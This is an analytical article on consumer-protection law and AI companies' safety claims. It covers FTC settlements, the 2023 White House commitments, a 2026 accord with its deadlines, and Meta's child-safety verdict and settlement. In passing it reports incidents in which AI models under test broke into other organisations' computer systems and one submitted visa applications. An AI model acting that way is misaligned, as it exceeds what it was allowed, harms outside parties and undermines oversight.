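Claiming "zero" bias is even riskier than claiming "98%", because a single reliable finding of bias would disprove it. But the FTC didn't need to find bias, because the lack of tests was enough for its case. The order, which became final in January 2025, bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting the software's accuracy or its performance across genders, ethnicities and skin tones. Claims about lack of bias require "competent and reliable testing", according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech’s Unbacked Claims* (2024).

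The July 2024 case against NGL concerned marketing claims that included no percentage. NGL's app let teenagers receive anonymous messages from friends and followers. NGL marketed it as "a safe space for teens", as Frankfurt Kurnit reports, and said it used "world class AI content moderation", according to the complaint as quoted by the law firm Perkins Coie. On its own, "world class" would probably count as puffery. However, the FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney's Office interpreted NGL's marketing as a claim that its AI filtered out bullying and other harmful messages, and alleged that such messages got through.

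The settlement did not establish how many messages must get past a filter before it is false to say that the filter works. But the regulators had evidence that NGL knew about the problem. An FTC article reposted by PogoWasRight describes numerous reports of cyberbullying, harassment and self-harm made to the company, and an assistant principal's warning that students were sending threats through the app. The regulators alleged that NGL changed neither its marketing nor its product in response.

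NGL and two of its founders agreed to pay $5 million and to stop offering the app to anyone under 18. These terms are much harsher than those in the other cases, but the settlement also resolved charges about children's privacy, subscriptions and fake messages that NGL itself had sent to users. The terms therefore do not show what penalty a false claim about AI moderation would bring on its own. In a January 2025 list of its AI work, the FTC attributed the ban to the moderation claim, but the ban seems to fit better with a separate charge that marketing an anonymous messaging app to teenagers was unfair in itself.

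### Pieces and the hallucination rate

Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, settled with Pieces Technologies in 2024 over software that drafts clinical notes for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is incorrect or misleading output from a generative AI system. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%. The two figures are the same rate, so readers would need definitions to tell "critical" errors from "severe" ones.

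The reader would also need to know what Pieces was counting. The company said it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, which would contain about 54 severe errors at a rate of one per 100,000 summaries. If the rate was per statement instead, and each summary contained ten statements, there could be about 540. Such a low rate is also laborious to verify. By statisticians' usual rule of thumb, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000.

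Texas called the claimed rate "likely inaccurate" and alleged that the advertising "may have violated" its consumer-protection law, which is more tentative than the FTC's language about Workado. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the agreement requires Pieces to explain its metrics clearly or have an outside auditor substantiate them. The company must also tell hospital staff how far they should rely on the product. Pieces paid nothing, and told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed its stated rate was accurate. The agreement expires after five years, though Pieces says the state can end it after one year at the company's request.

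### Why these claims were easy to challenge

Most of the companies made claims specific enough to test easily. Workado and IntelliVision would have had difficulty arguing that "98.3%" and "zero" were figures of speech. The FTC could also use existing evidence, such as the students' published results and the reports from schools, or point out that a company had no tests.

Materiality was also easy to show, because the claims described what customers were buying. Accuracy matters to anyone paying for an AI detector. According to EFF, a typical Evolv contract cost five times as much as traditional metal detectors, and schools had little reason to pay the difference unless they believed the scanners were better.

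A general safety page is harder for regulators to challenge, partly because many of its readers use the product for free and for reasons other than its safety. But it may also contain claims like those in the settled cases. "Our filters block sexual content for teenagers" is close to NGL's claim, and a published detection rate is close to Workado's. A developer that tested a self-harm filter on single messages and then advertised the result for long conversations would make much the same mistake as Workado, even if it reported the test honestly.

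It is less clear how good the tests must be. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) says the standards for evidence of AI performance are still developing and will probably require information about both testing and training. Because the companies settled, no judge has decided questions such as how closely test data must resemble real use.

The cases may also encourage companies to publish less, because a firm that gives no error rate cannot give a false one. Evolv's slogans had already become vaguer after critical reporting by IPVM. Cera and Koppelman recount that the company went from promising to "end the active shooter and terrorist threat" to "creating safer experiences". A school can learn almost nothing from the newer phrase. The Texas settlement is better in this respect, because Pieces can keep publishing a rate as long as it explains the rate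 or has it audited.

### The FTC under new leadership

The FTC announced the NGL, Evolv and IntelliVision cases while Lina Khan was its chair. Under Khan, the agency also began Operation AI Comply in September 2024, with five actions against companies it accused of using AI to deceive or harm consumers. Three concerned schemes that promised people business income. The others were against DoNotPay, which sold an AI legal service, and Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool. Ferguson replaced Khan as chair in January 2025.

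The FTC continued to pursue cases about false claims. Ecommerce Empire Builders, which had promised customers an "AI-powered Ecommerce Empire", agreed in May 2025 to a ban on selling business opportunities and to hand over assets for refunds, according to the FTC. The agency announced the Workado case under Ferguson, and the three commissioners, all Republicans, unanimously approved the final order.

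On 22 December 2025, the FTC's two remaining commissioners set aside its December 2024 order against Rytr, with the company's consent. The order had banned Rytr from offering any service for generating reviews. The FTC had objected that Rytr's tool could produce detailed customer reviews from very little input, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them. The commissioners were acting on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which directed the FTC to review its past orders and undo any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Inside Privacy describes the decision as the FTC's first action under the plan.

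The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives the legal reasons. A company can be liable for giving others the means to deceive, and the commissioners identified three situations in which courts or the agency had recognised such liability: the supplier provides the deceptive marketing material itself, sells an inherently deceptive product, or knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to break the law. The commissioners found none of these in the complaint against Rytr. The tool had legitimate uses, such as drafting a review for a customer to edit, and the earlier Commission had not alleged that anyone had published a false review. The commissioners also rejected the unfairness charge, largely on the grounds Ferguson had given in dissent.

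The FTC had accused Rytr of supplying a tool that others might misuse, whereas the cases against Evolv, IntelliVision and Workado concerned the companies' claims about their own products. The commissioners drew this distinction themselves, writing that the agency would continue to act against companies that "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI" and citing the DoNotPay order as an example. The reversal therefore offers little help to a developer accused of making false safety claims, though it would be more useful to one accused only of releasing a model that somebody else misused. It also shows that a 20-year consent order can end much sooner if new commissioners think the original case was wrong.

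## Pledges made at the White House in 2023 and 2026

The companies in those settlements had advertised particular products. The largest AI developers have also made promises about their own conduct, including twice at the White House, under President Biden in July 2023 and beside President Trump in September 2026. Whether a company would be liable for breaking such a promise depends largely on the wording, and both pledges contain a few firm clauses and many vague ones.

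### What the companies promised in 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first commitments on 21 July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, they agreed to:

1. have staff and outside experts probe new models for dangerous behaviour (red-teaming)
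2. share information about risks, and about attempts to get around safeguards, with governments and other companies
3. protect the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers a thief would need to run a copy
4. reward outsiders who report weaknesses
5. develop watermarks or similar ways to identify AI-generated audio and images
6. publish each model's capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses
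7. prioritise research on risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy
8. support AI research on society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer, and help people learn about AI.

The testing pledge is among the firmest. The companies promised red-teaming for "all major public releases of new models within scope", and the text lists the risks that tests should cover: biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias. However, they promised only to give these risks "significant attention". One part of the security pledge is more exact, because it limits access to model weights to people "whose job function requires it". The companies are much vaguer when they "commit generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children, and a regulator could hardly prove that a company had failed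 to protect children generally.

The words "within scope" weaken even the firm clauses. The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could have released a model equal to GPT-4 without testing it and without breaking the commitments. When the second group signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best one. That still left out smaller and cheaper models, which may reach far more people. The companies also said they intended to follow the commitments only until regulations on the same issues came into force, so they could dispute when a pledge ended. The pledges outlasted Biden's executive order on AI, which the Trump administration rescinded.

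### Whether a broken pledge is deception

Soon after the announcement, Kelley Drye argued that the FTC could enforce the pledges. This argument faces several objections. The first concerns the audience, because the companies made their promises at a government event and the FTC protects consumers.

Kelley Drye answered that senior officials from all seven companies had publicly affirmed the principles, and that Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had also posted or explained them on their websites. One stated goal of the commitments was to increase public trust, so a signatory would struggle to argue that it was speaking only to officials. The case is stronger against a company that repeated the pledges to its customers than against one that only signed a White House document.

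On vagueness, Kelley Drye relied on the FTC's attention to the overall impression. This argument matters most for pledges with a limited scope. A reader who learns from a company's blog that it tests its models before release will not guess that the promise covers only models more powerful than any rival's. If the post left out that limit, the company may have told a half-truth. But this would be an implied claim, so the regulator might need a survey. The argument is weaker for a clause such as "protecting children", because a consumer can't learn from it what the company will do, however they read it.

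Some of the promises are more clearly material than others. The promise to publish a model's limitations is the easiest to connect with a consumer's choice, because that information helps people decide what to use the model for. The promise to secure model weights is harder to connect. If a rival or a foreign government stole the weights, the public might be in more danger, but the chatbot would work as before for paying customers. Similarly, failing to test whether a model can help with biological weapons might endanger the public without changing how the chatbot works for customers. For these two promises, a company would have a better chance of rebutting the presumption that safety claims are material.

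Kelley Drye predicted that the FTC "probably will" find ways to enforce the pledges. More than three years later, no FTC complaint against a signatory appears to have been based on them, likely because a breach is harder to prove than in the Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield cases. In many of those cases, a company claimed to belong to a programme after its certification had lapsed, and the FTC could check the claim against an official list. Nobody kept such a list for the AI pledges, and the White House set up no system to monitor them, so a regulator would first have to find out what each company had done.

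### How well the companies kept the 2023 pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by four researchers from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company does internal red-teaming or pays for reports of weaknesses. The researchers counted only information that the companies themselves had made public by the end of 2024.

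Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores. They attributed much of the disagreement to the pledges' ambiguous wording. If careful readers with a written rubric disagree on about a quarter of the scores, some clauses may be too indefinite for consumers to rely on, although ambiguity does not necessarily protect a company.

The average score was 53%, and no company met every indicator.

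| Company | Signed | Indicators met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 67% |
| Meta | July 2023 | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 50% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | 47% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% |
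| Scale AI | September 2023 | 40% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 37% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13% |

The paper's text gives Palantir and Scale AI 37% each, but its scores for individual indicators add up to the figures shown here, which also yield the average it reports.

OpenAI's score of 83% reflects the public evidence that the researchers found, not the share of promises the company kept. A company received a zero on an indicator if the researchers found no adequate public evidence, though it may have done the work without describing it. The companies had promised to publish information about their compliance only in the commitment on public reporting. Some scores may also be generous, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta received the point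 for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some exploitation.

The companies scored worst on the security of model weights. Their average is 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its results section, a difference due entirely to Palantir, which gets no points in one calculation and full marks in the other. Secrecy explains part of the low score, since a company that described its defences in full would help thieves. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for the next-lowest average, 34% for rewarding outside reports of weaknesses, because a reward works only if people know about it. The highest average, 92% for watermarking, overstates the companies' performance because half of them made no audio or image models and got the points automatically. The other half averaged 84%.

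The results are mixed for the two pledges that Kelley Drye considered concrete enough to enforce immediately. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming that covered all the listed risks. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps market them. But OpenAI, the highest scorer, got no credit for reporting limitations, because the researchers counted only limitations specific to the model, not those of AI in general. A regulator could not sue on these scores alone but could use them to decide which documents to request.

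Companies' later claims to have kept the pledges may be easier for regulators to challenge than the pledges themselves. Meta said that publishing material about its models met its commitment to share information, but the researchers thought the pledge called for sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce pointed to a programme that pays people for finding security flaws, without saying that it covered the company's AI systems. "We have fulfilled our commitment" is a statement about the present, so a company needs evidence for it at the time of publication. Anthropic's web page lists the company's commitments beside the actions it has taken, which is more useful to readers than a general assurance and also gives a regulator more statements to check.

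### The Seoul commitments and Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. Nine had already signed the White House pledges. The others included Elon Musk's xAI, the French developer Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and China's Zhipu. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* lists the three aims of the eight Seoul commitments as better risk management, more accountability for safe development and deployment, and enough transparency towards outsiders. The core component of the commitments was the safety framework.

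The best-known dispute over these commitments concerned Google. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public without a system card. That spring it explained the omission by describing the release as experimental. It published a short card about three weeks after the release and more detail at the end of April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments and setting a dangerous precedent. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that Britain's AI Security Institute and other outside testers rigorously checked its models.

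Google's reply addressed whether anyone had tested the model, but the parliamentarians also objected that the public could use it for weeks before seeing the results. Under the FTC's approach, the case would depend on what Google had led people to expect. The Seoul text calls for public transparency but sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model, so a regulator would have to persuade a court that consumers understood the pledge to mean a report by the day of release. The word "experimental" helps Google only if users saw it and took it as a warning that the safety information was incomplete. Google would have had a much weaker defense if it had promised a report "with every public release".

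### The accord of 29 September 2026

The second White House pledge followed a series of incidents in which AI models being tested got into other organisations' computer systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic had reported four such cases and that OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. Trump signed the accord with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, which was by then part of SpaceX. All the companies except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon had signed in 2023 but were not among the six.

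The document is two pages long, and one of them holds the signatures. "Super intelligence" is the term that Trump has told federal agencies to use for artificial intelligence, so the title does not imply that the accord covers only some future, more powerful technology. Mascellino describes four steps for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

1. set up internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release
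2. have an internal team check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls
4. have an independent committee of the board oversee the work and receive the auditors' reports.

The 2026 accord is narrower than the 2023 commitments, which covered many subjects, including children, watermarks and climate research. It is about how a company supervises itself, and a regulator can more easily determine whether a board committee exists than whether a company has advanced privacy. The drawback for the public is that the accord's four steps send audit reports to the board and do not call for anyone to publish them, whereas in 2023 the companies promised public reports on their models. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies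 were already taking some of these steps in some form or had previously promised to.

The most demanding clause, in the first step, says companies should "ensure" that their models do not hack or gain access to technical systems in unintended ways. Taken literally, this promises a result, so one new break-in after the signing would be a breach. A signatory would answer that "should" expresses an aim, and that nobody who had read about the earlier incidents could expect perfection. It could add that the usual victim of such a break-in is another organisation, not a customer who relied on the promise. The promise of "robust internal controls" is weaker still, because "robust" has no measure. The promises to have an external auditor and a board committee are the firmest, since a company either has them or does not.

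Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies "have to self-police". CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* quotes the phrase "almost like a constitution" in its headline. Such descriptions could lead people to think the promises are firmer than they are. But under deception law, a company is responsible for its own statements, so a regulator could use the president's words only if a company had adopted them. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, unlike the European code of practice for AI developers, which is tied to a binding law. According to the accord's text, over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", but this commits nobody to anything, and Trump promised the same day not to limit AI development.

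Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but left out the FTC. The omission has no legal effect, because the FTC's power over deceptive statements comes from statute, not from the accord. The day after the signing, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

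The signatories would find it hard to deny that they were addressing the public. NPR reports that the meeting was meant to calm Americans' fears about AI, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. It is less clear that the promises affect what anyone buys, since few people choose a chatbot for its maker's board committees. A hospital, bank or government department that lets an AI agent into its own systems has more reason to care whether an independent party has checked the controls.

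Critics doubted that the accord would change much. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm to Americans. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned relying so heavily on self-policing. Jia's colleague Shri Narayanan was more favourable, saying he thought the accord balanced regulation with room to innovate, including in safety. Consumer law offers only part of the liability that Pascal wants, because it can only hold companies to promises they have already made.

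### From general promises to dates

On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, would help lead it. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the task force's first action followed an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. The task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

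The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's council of science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with military uses, and control of models and accountability for them.

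The accord set no dates for its four steps. On 3 December, after a meeting with the six companies, the White House published five deadlines, which remain voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Little, because an existing team may qualify |
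| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether the company names one |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | Whether the company has announced them, and later whether it kept to the dates |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Nothing, unless the company publishes the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting at which an independent board committee reviews compliance | Little, because "aim" allows for delay |

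The deadline for hiring an auditor comes closest to the delivery guarantees that the FTC has enforced, because a company with no auditor on 1 January will have missed it. But as Stan points out, there is no date by which the auditors must finish their work, so a company could meet the deadline just by signing a contract. And because the White House published the list on its own social media account, a regulator would want to find the same promise in a company's own words, such as a statement to customers on its safety page that it has met the deadlines.

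Such a page would probably describe the auditor as independent, the word the FTC challenged in Evolv's advertising. An AI developer that limited the audit to the controls it thought strongest, or edited the report before the board saw it, could face the same charge even if it had hired the auditor on time.

Ferguson's two roles complicate enforcement, because the chair of the FTC, which could sue over a broken promise, is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the deadlines. Ferguson will therefore know in some detail what the companies promised. But a company accused of breaking its word could reply that the task force had accepted its work as sufficient. An industry body's approval would not automatically protect the company, but the FTC has not had to decide how much weight to give approval from a government body that its own chair helps run.

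## The states' cases against Meta over its child-safety statements

Meta signed both White House pledges, but its costliest dispute over safety statements is about what it told families about Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had made misleading statements and exploited children's inexperience, and in August the company settled similar claims by nearly every other state. New Mexico's main accusation was about Meta's general assurance that the platforms were safe for children. That assurance was less precise than the figures Workado and IntelliVision had advertised, which a regulator could compare with test results.

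### What Meta published and what its staff had found

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 under the state's Unfair Practices Act and the law of public nuisance, which lets a state ask a court to stop conduct that harms the whole community. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), Meta publicly described its platforms as safe for children despite repeated warnings from its own employees and outside child-safety experts.

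Jurors heard the Unfair Practices Act claims from 2 February to 24 March 2026. The judge, Bryan Biedscheid, then held a second trial without a jury in May to decide the nuisance claim. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) draws on evidence from both trials, including these internal records:

| Date | Internal record | What Meta's staff had found or written |
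|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Report on design features | Autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications were "addictive-like" |
| June 2019 | Tests of Instagram's recommendations | 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers |
| May 2020 | "Teen Fundamentals" presentation | Emotion and novelty drive teenagers' decisions and make them "very vulnerable" |
| October 2020 | Staff chat | The "People You May Know" feature accounted for 80% of violating connections between adults and minors |
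| August 2022 | "Late Night Use" presentation | 18.3% of teenagers using Instagram in a week showed behaviour associated with problematic use |
| June 2023 | "Youth Well-being" presentation | Younger users reported the most interference with their lives from using the apps |

Some of these figures are hard to interpret. The 26% means little without the share of all Instagram users who were teenagers, the 80% comes from one employee's remark in a chat, and behaviour "associated with problematic use" is not a diagnosis. But the state could show deception without proving a particular injury. It needed to show that Meta's staff believed something different from what Meta told the public, and even rough internal estimates can be evidence of that.

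Meta published figures on harmful content in its Community Standards Enforcement Reports, which give the "prevalence" of violations of its own rules. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness for the nuisance trial, testified that these reports reflect Meta's ability to detect problems, not how often the problems occur. If 1,000 teenagers received sexual messages from adults and Meta's systems recognised 200 of the messages as violations, the published figure would, on Lubin's account, reflect only those 200. The figure could be accurate and still mislead a parent who took it for a teenager's real chance of receiving such a message. Workado's accuracy figure had a similar flaw.

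The reports were also hard to find. Meta's home page had no direct link to the section that held them, and app users had to go through a menu, a help page and a button for community guidelines. Meta did not show users a link when they signed up. Biedscheid found that the reports did not sufficiently disclose the risks to young users or correct Meta's misrepresentations.

Biedscheid's finding undercuts Meta's main factual defence. Meta's lawyers argued at trial that the company discloses risks and tries to remove harmful content, according to PBS's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children in 1st wave*. The finding also matches the FTC's view of fine print.

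### How the jury counted 75,000 violations

WTOP's *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law at trial* (2026) reports that jurors found against Meta on two grounds, making false or misleading statements and engaging in "unconscionable" practices that took unfair advantage of children's vulnerability and inexperience. Quartz reports that they also found Meta had acted deliberately. According to Expert Institute, there were 37,500 violations on each ground, penalized at the legal maximum of $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million.

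The violations were counted by person, not by false statement. Biedscheid instructed jurors to count the New Mexicans under 18 who had used the platforms because they lacked proper information about the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had had it. The state had sought roughly $2 billion, based on 208,000 monthly teenage users. At $5,000 per user on each of the two grounds, the total would have been $2.08 billion. The jury accepted the maximum rate but applied it to a number equal to about 18% of those users.

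To set the penalty, New Mexico's jurors had to estimate how many choices the missing information would have changed. This is a more demanding question than materiality, which requires only a likely effect on choices. No survey can measure that number exactly after the fact, and a juror told the Santa Fe New Mexican that the jury's number was an estimate of how many teenagers Meta might have affected.

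Counting people rather than statements also makes a false general assurance expensive, because a company repeats it to everybody. If the court had counted each false statement once, a hundred of them would have cost Meta at most $500,000, and the actual penalty was 750 times that amount.

Biedscheid's account of the verdict does not identify the statements that jurors thought were false or misleading. Other companies' lawyers can learn from the case how a court may count violations, but not which statements on a safety page would count as violations.

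### What makes up the $942 million

The reported total of $942 million combines the jury's $375 million penalty with $567 million that Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay on 6 August for the public nuisance. The second sum goes into a fund for dealing with the harm:

| Use of the fund | Amount |
|---|---|
| Treatment | $420 million |
| Screening and assessment | $90 million |
| Awareness and prevention | $33 million |
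| Referral and coordination | $15 million |
| Running and evaluating the programme | $9 million |

The state had proposed a 15-year plan. Biedscheid cut it to five years and reduced the amount further because other social media companies shared responsibility. IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* compares the fund to money for cleaning up pollution and distinguishes it from the jury's penalty for past misconduct. The count that covered misleading statements accounts for $187.5 million of the $942 million total, about a fifth, so news reports that present the whole sum as a penalty for misleading the public overstate that penalty.

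The deception verdict still helped the state win its nuisance claim. Biedscheid treated the 75,000 violations as evidence that Meta's conduct was unreasonable, which the claim required, though he thought the state had also proved this in other ways. He also found that Meta's inadequate disclosures contributed to the nuisance, because parents and teachers could not protect children from risks they didn't know about.

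Meta told Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* that it disagreed with the ruling and would appeal.

### Section 230 and a company's own words

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. Courts in New Mexico ask three questions: whether the defendant runs an interactive computer service, whether the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and whether the information came from someone else. The second question usually decides cases about safety statements, and the answer depends on the source of the duty the company allegedly broke.

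A parent's claim that Meta failed to remove a stranger's harmful post fails because it alleges a publisher's duty to edit. A state that sues Meta for telling parents such posts were rare, when its staff knew otherwise, is instead relying on the ordinary duty of any business not to mislead its customers. Meta could meet that duty by describing the risk accurately, without removing any posts.

*Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a federal appeals court decision that Biedscheid cited on where a duty comes from, illustrates the difference. Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her, and a Yahoo employee promised to have them taken down. The court rejected her claim that Yahoo was negligent in leaving them up, but let her pursue a claim based on the broken promise. In October 2024 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers made a similar distinction in the multistate case against Meta. She held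 that Section 230 barred parts of the states' claims about product features, but let their claims about misleading statements proceed.

New Mexico planned its case around this distinction, accusing Meta of deceptive conduct and harmful design rather than suing it as a publisher. Biedscheid's August ruling on Section 230 concerned the nuisance claim, a harder case than deception because the harm partly reached children through other users' posts and messages. He allowed the claim because the state was challenging the effects of Meta's own features. No court in New Mexico had decided a closely similar case, so he relied on rulings from elsewhere about TikTok and Snapchat.

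### Free speech and puffery

Free-speech concerns affected the remedies more than Meta's liability. Biedscheid agreed with the state that autoplay, infinite scroll, visible "like" counts and recommendation algorithms together encourage addictive or problematic use. But he refused to restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or the algorithms, because they determine how users see other people's posts and an order could conflict with the First Amendment and Section 230. He was also reluctant to impose limits on one company that its competitors could ignore. "Like" counts and notifications have less to do with content, so he ordered Meta to hide the counts from teenagers by default and stop most notifications to them at night and during school hours.

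Biedscheid ordered disclosure for the features he would not restrict. Meta must show users in New Mexico a banner linking to its safety information, at least weekly for teenagers and at least monthly for adults. For their first 30 days, new teenage users will also see a daily screen about safe use, the available tools and how to reset the algorithm's recommendations. The state can edit these texts and must approve them, although Biedscheid wrote that they need not frighten anyone. Requiring Meta to publish government-approved wording raises a separate free-speech question, which the company could pursue on appeal.

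The judgment contains no ruling on puffery or opinion. The verdict implies that jurors took at least some of Meta's assurances seriously, but a jury's decision doesn't establish for other courts where puffery ends. For example, Meta's reply to the March verdict, quoted in TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*, included the statement "We work hard to keep people safe on our platforms," which can't be proved false because it gives no measure to check. Meta also said it is "clear about the challenges" of removing harmful content, which is easier to test because a court can look at what Meta disclosed and where.

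"Safe for children" falls somewhere between the two. No reasonable parent would expect a social network to be free of all risk, and Meta could call the phrase an opinion. The internal records weaken that defence because they suggest Meta may not have honestly held the opinion. They also allow the phrase to be read more narrowly, as a claim that Meta knew of no serious, widespread danger to children from its own recommendations.

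### The $18 billion settlement

The federal trial of claims against Meta by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey began in Oakland on 18 August 2026. According to the California Attorney General's Office, the states accused Meta of designing features that drive compulsive use while misleading families about the risks. Meta settled in the second week, before a verdict. Ortutay, Chan and Huamani report in *Meta Reaches $18B Settlement With States* that the agreement covers 48 states. New Mexico had already won its own case, and Florida's attorney general thought the terms were too lenient.

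Meta put the cost at about $18 billion, while the states announced a maximum of $17.1 billion. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) added up the payments in the agreement and reached $17.2 billion:

| Payment | Amount | When Meta owes it |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed instalments | $11.66 billion | In ten instalments over about a decade |
| Conditional instalments | $5.02 billion | Only if competitors accept similar limits and a further financial condition is met |
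| Costs of the investigation and lawsuit | $75 million | Within 30 days |
| Separate claims about sharing Facebook users' data | $459 million | Regardless of what competitors do |

Meta is certain to owe about $12.2 billion, some of which is unrelated to children. A state can collect its conditional share only after Meta's competitors Snap, TikTok and YouTube have each adopted limits on teenagers' use, whether by agreement, by law, or voluntarily with an auditor's certification.

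Meta will, by default, limit teenagers to two hours a day across its platforms and block most features between midnight and 6 a.m. Teenagers can loosen these limits only with a parent's approval. Meta must also hide "like" counts, remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and estimate users' ages more accurately. An independent auditor will review parts of this work. The company denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. Individuals and school districts can continue their own lawsuits.

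These main terms govern how the apps work, whereas the FTC's orders against Evolv and Workado govern what those companies may claim. But the terms will make some future claims easier to check. In announcing the agreement, Meta (2026) promised "strict daily time limits teens can't turn off". The two-hour limit excludes messaging and any video of at least 22 minutes, but a parent who read only that phrase might expect all use of the apps to stop after two hours. Whether the announcement as a whole could mislead depends on how plainly it explains the exceptions.

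The age checks create a similar risk. Within a year, a commercially available method must wrongly classify as adults no more than 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds and no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds. Meta could meet both targets and still make a false statement if it told parents that every teenager has the protections.

### What carries over to a chatbot maker

In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) describes the case against Meta as the states' template. According to the article, OpenAI will probably argue that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech, that the people harmed were already in crisis, and that the company has since added protections.

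The last two arguments did not help Meta much in New Mexico. Biedscheid accepted that many things damage teenagers' mental health, but held that Meta must take its users as it finds them. He also credited Meta with significant improvements during the lawsuit, but still ordered it to keep them in place. Neither argument directly rebuts a deception claim, because a statement can mislead a healthy user, and a safeguard added in 2026 does not make a 2024 statement true.

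The speech argument may be stronger, but it works best against orders that would change what a chatbot writes. A state that objects to a sentence on OpenAI's safety page is challenging the company's description of its product. Even against claims about harmful output, Section 230 is probably less useful to a chatbot maker than to Meta, because the chatbot composes its own answers. The developer would have to argue that the information came from users or from the people who wrote its training data.

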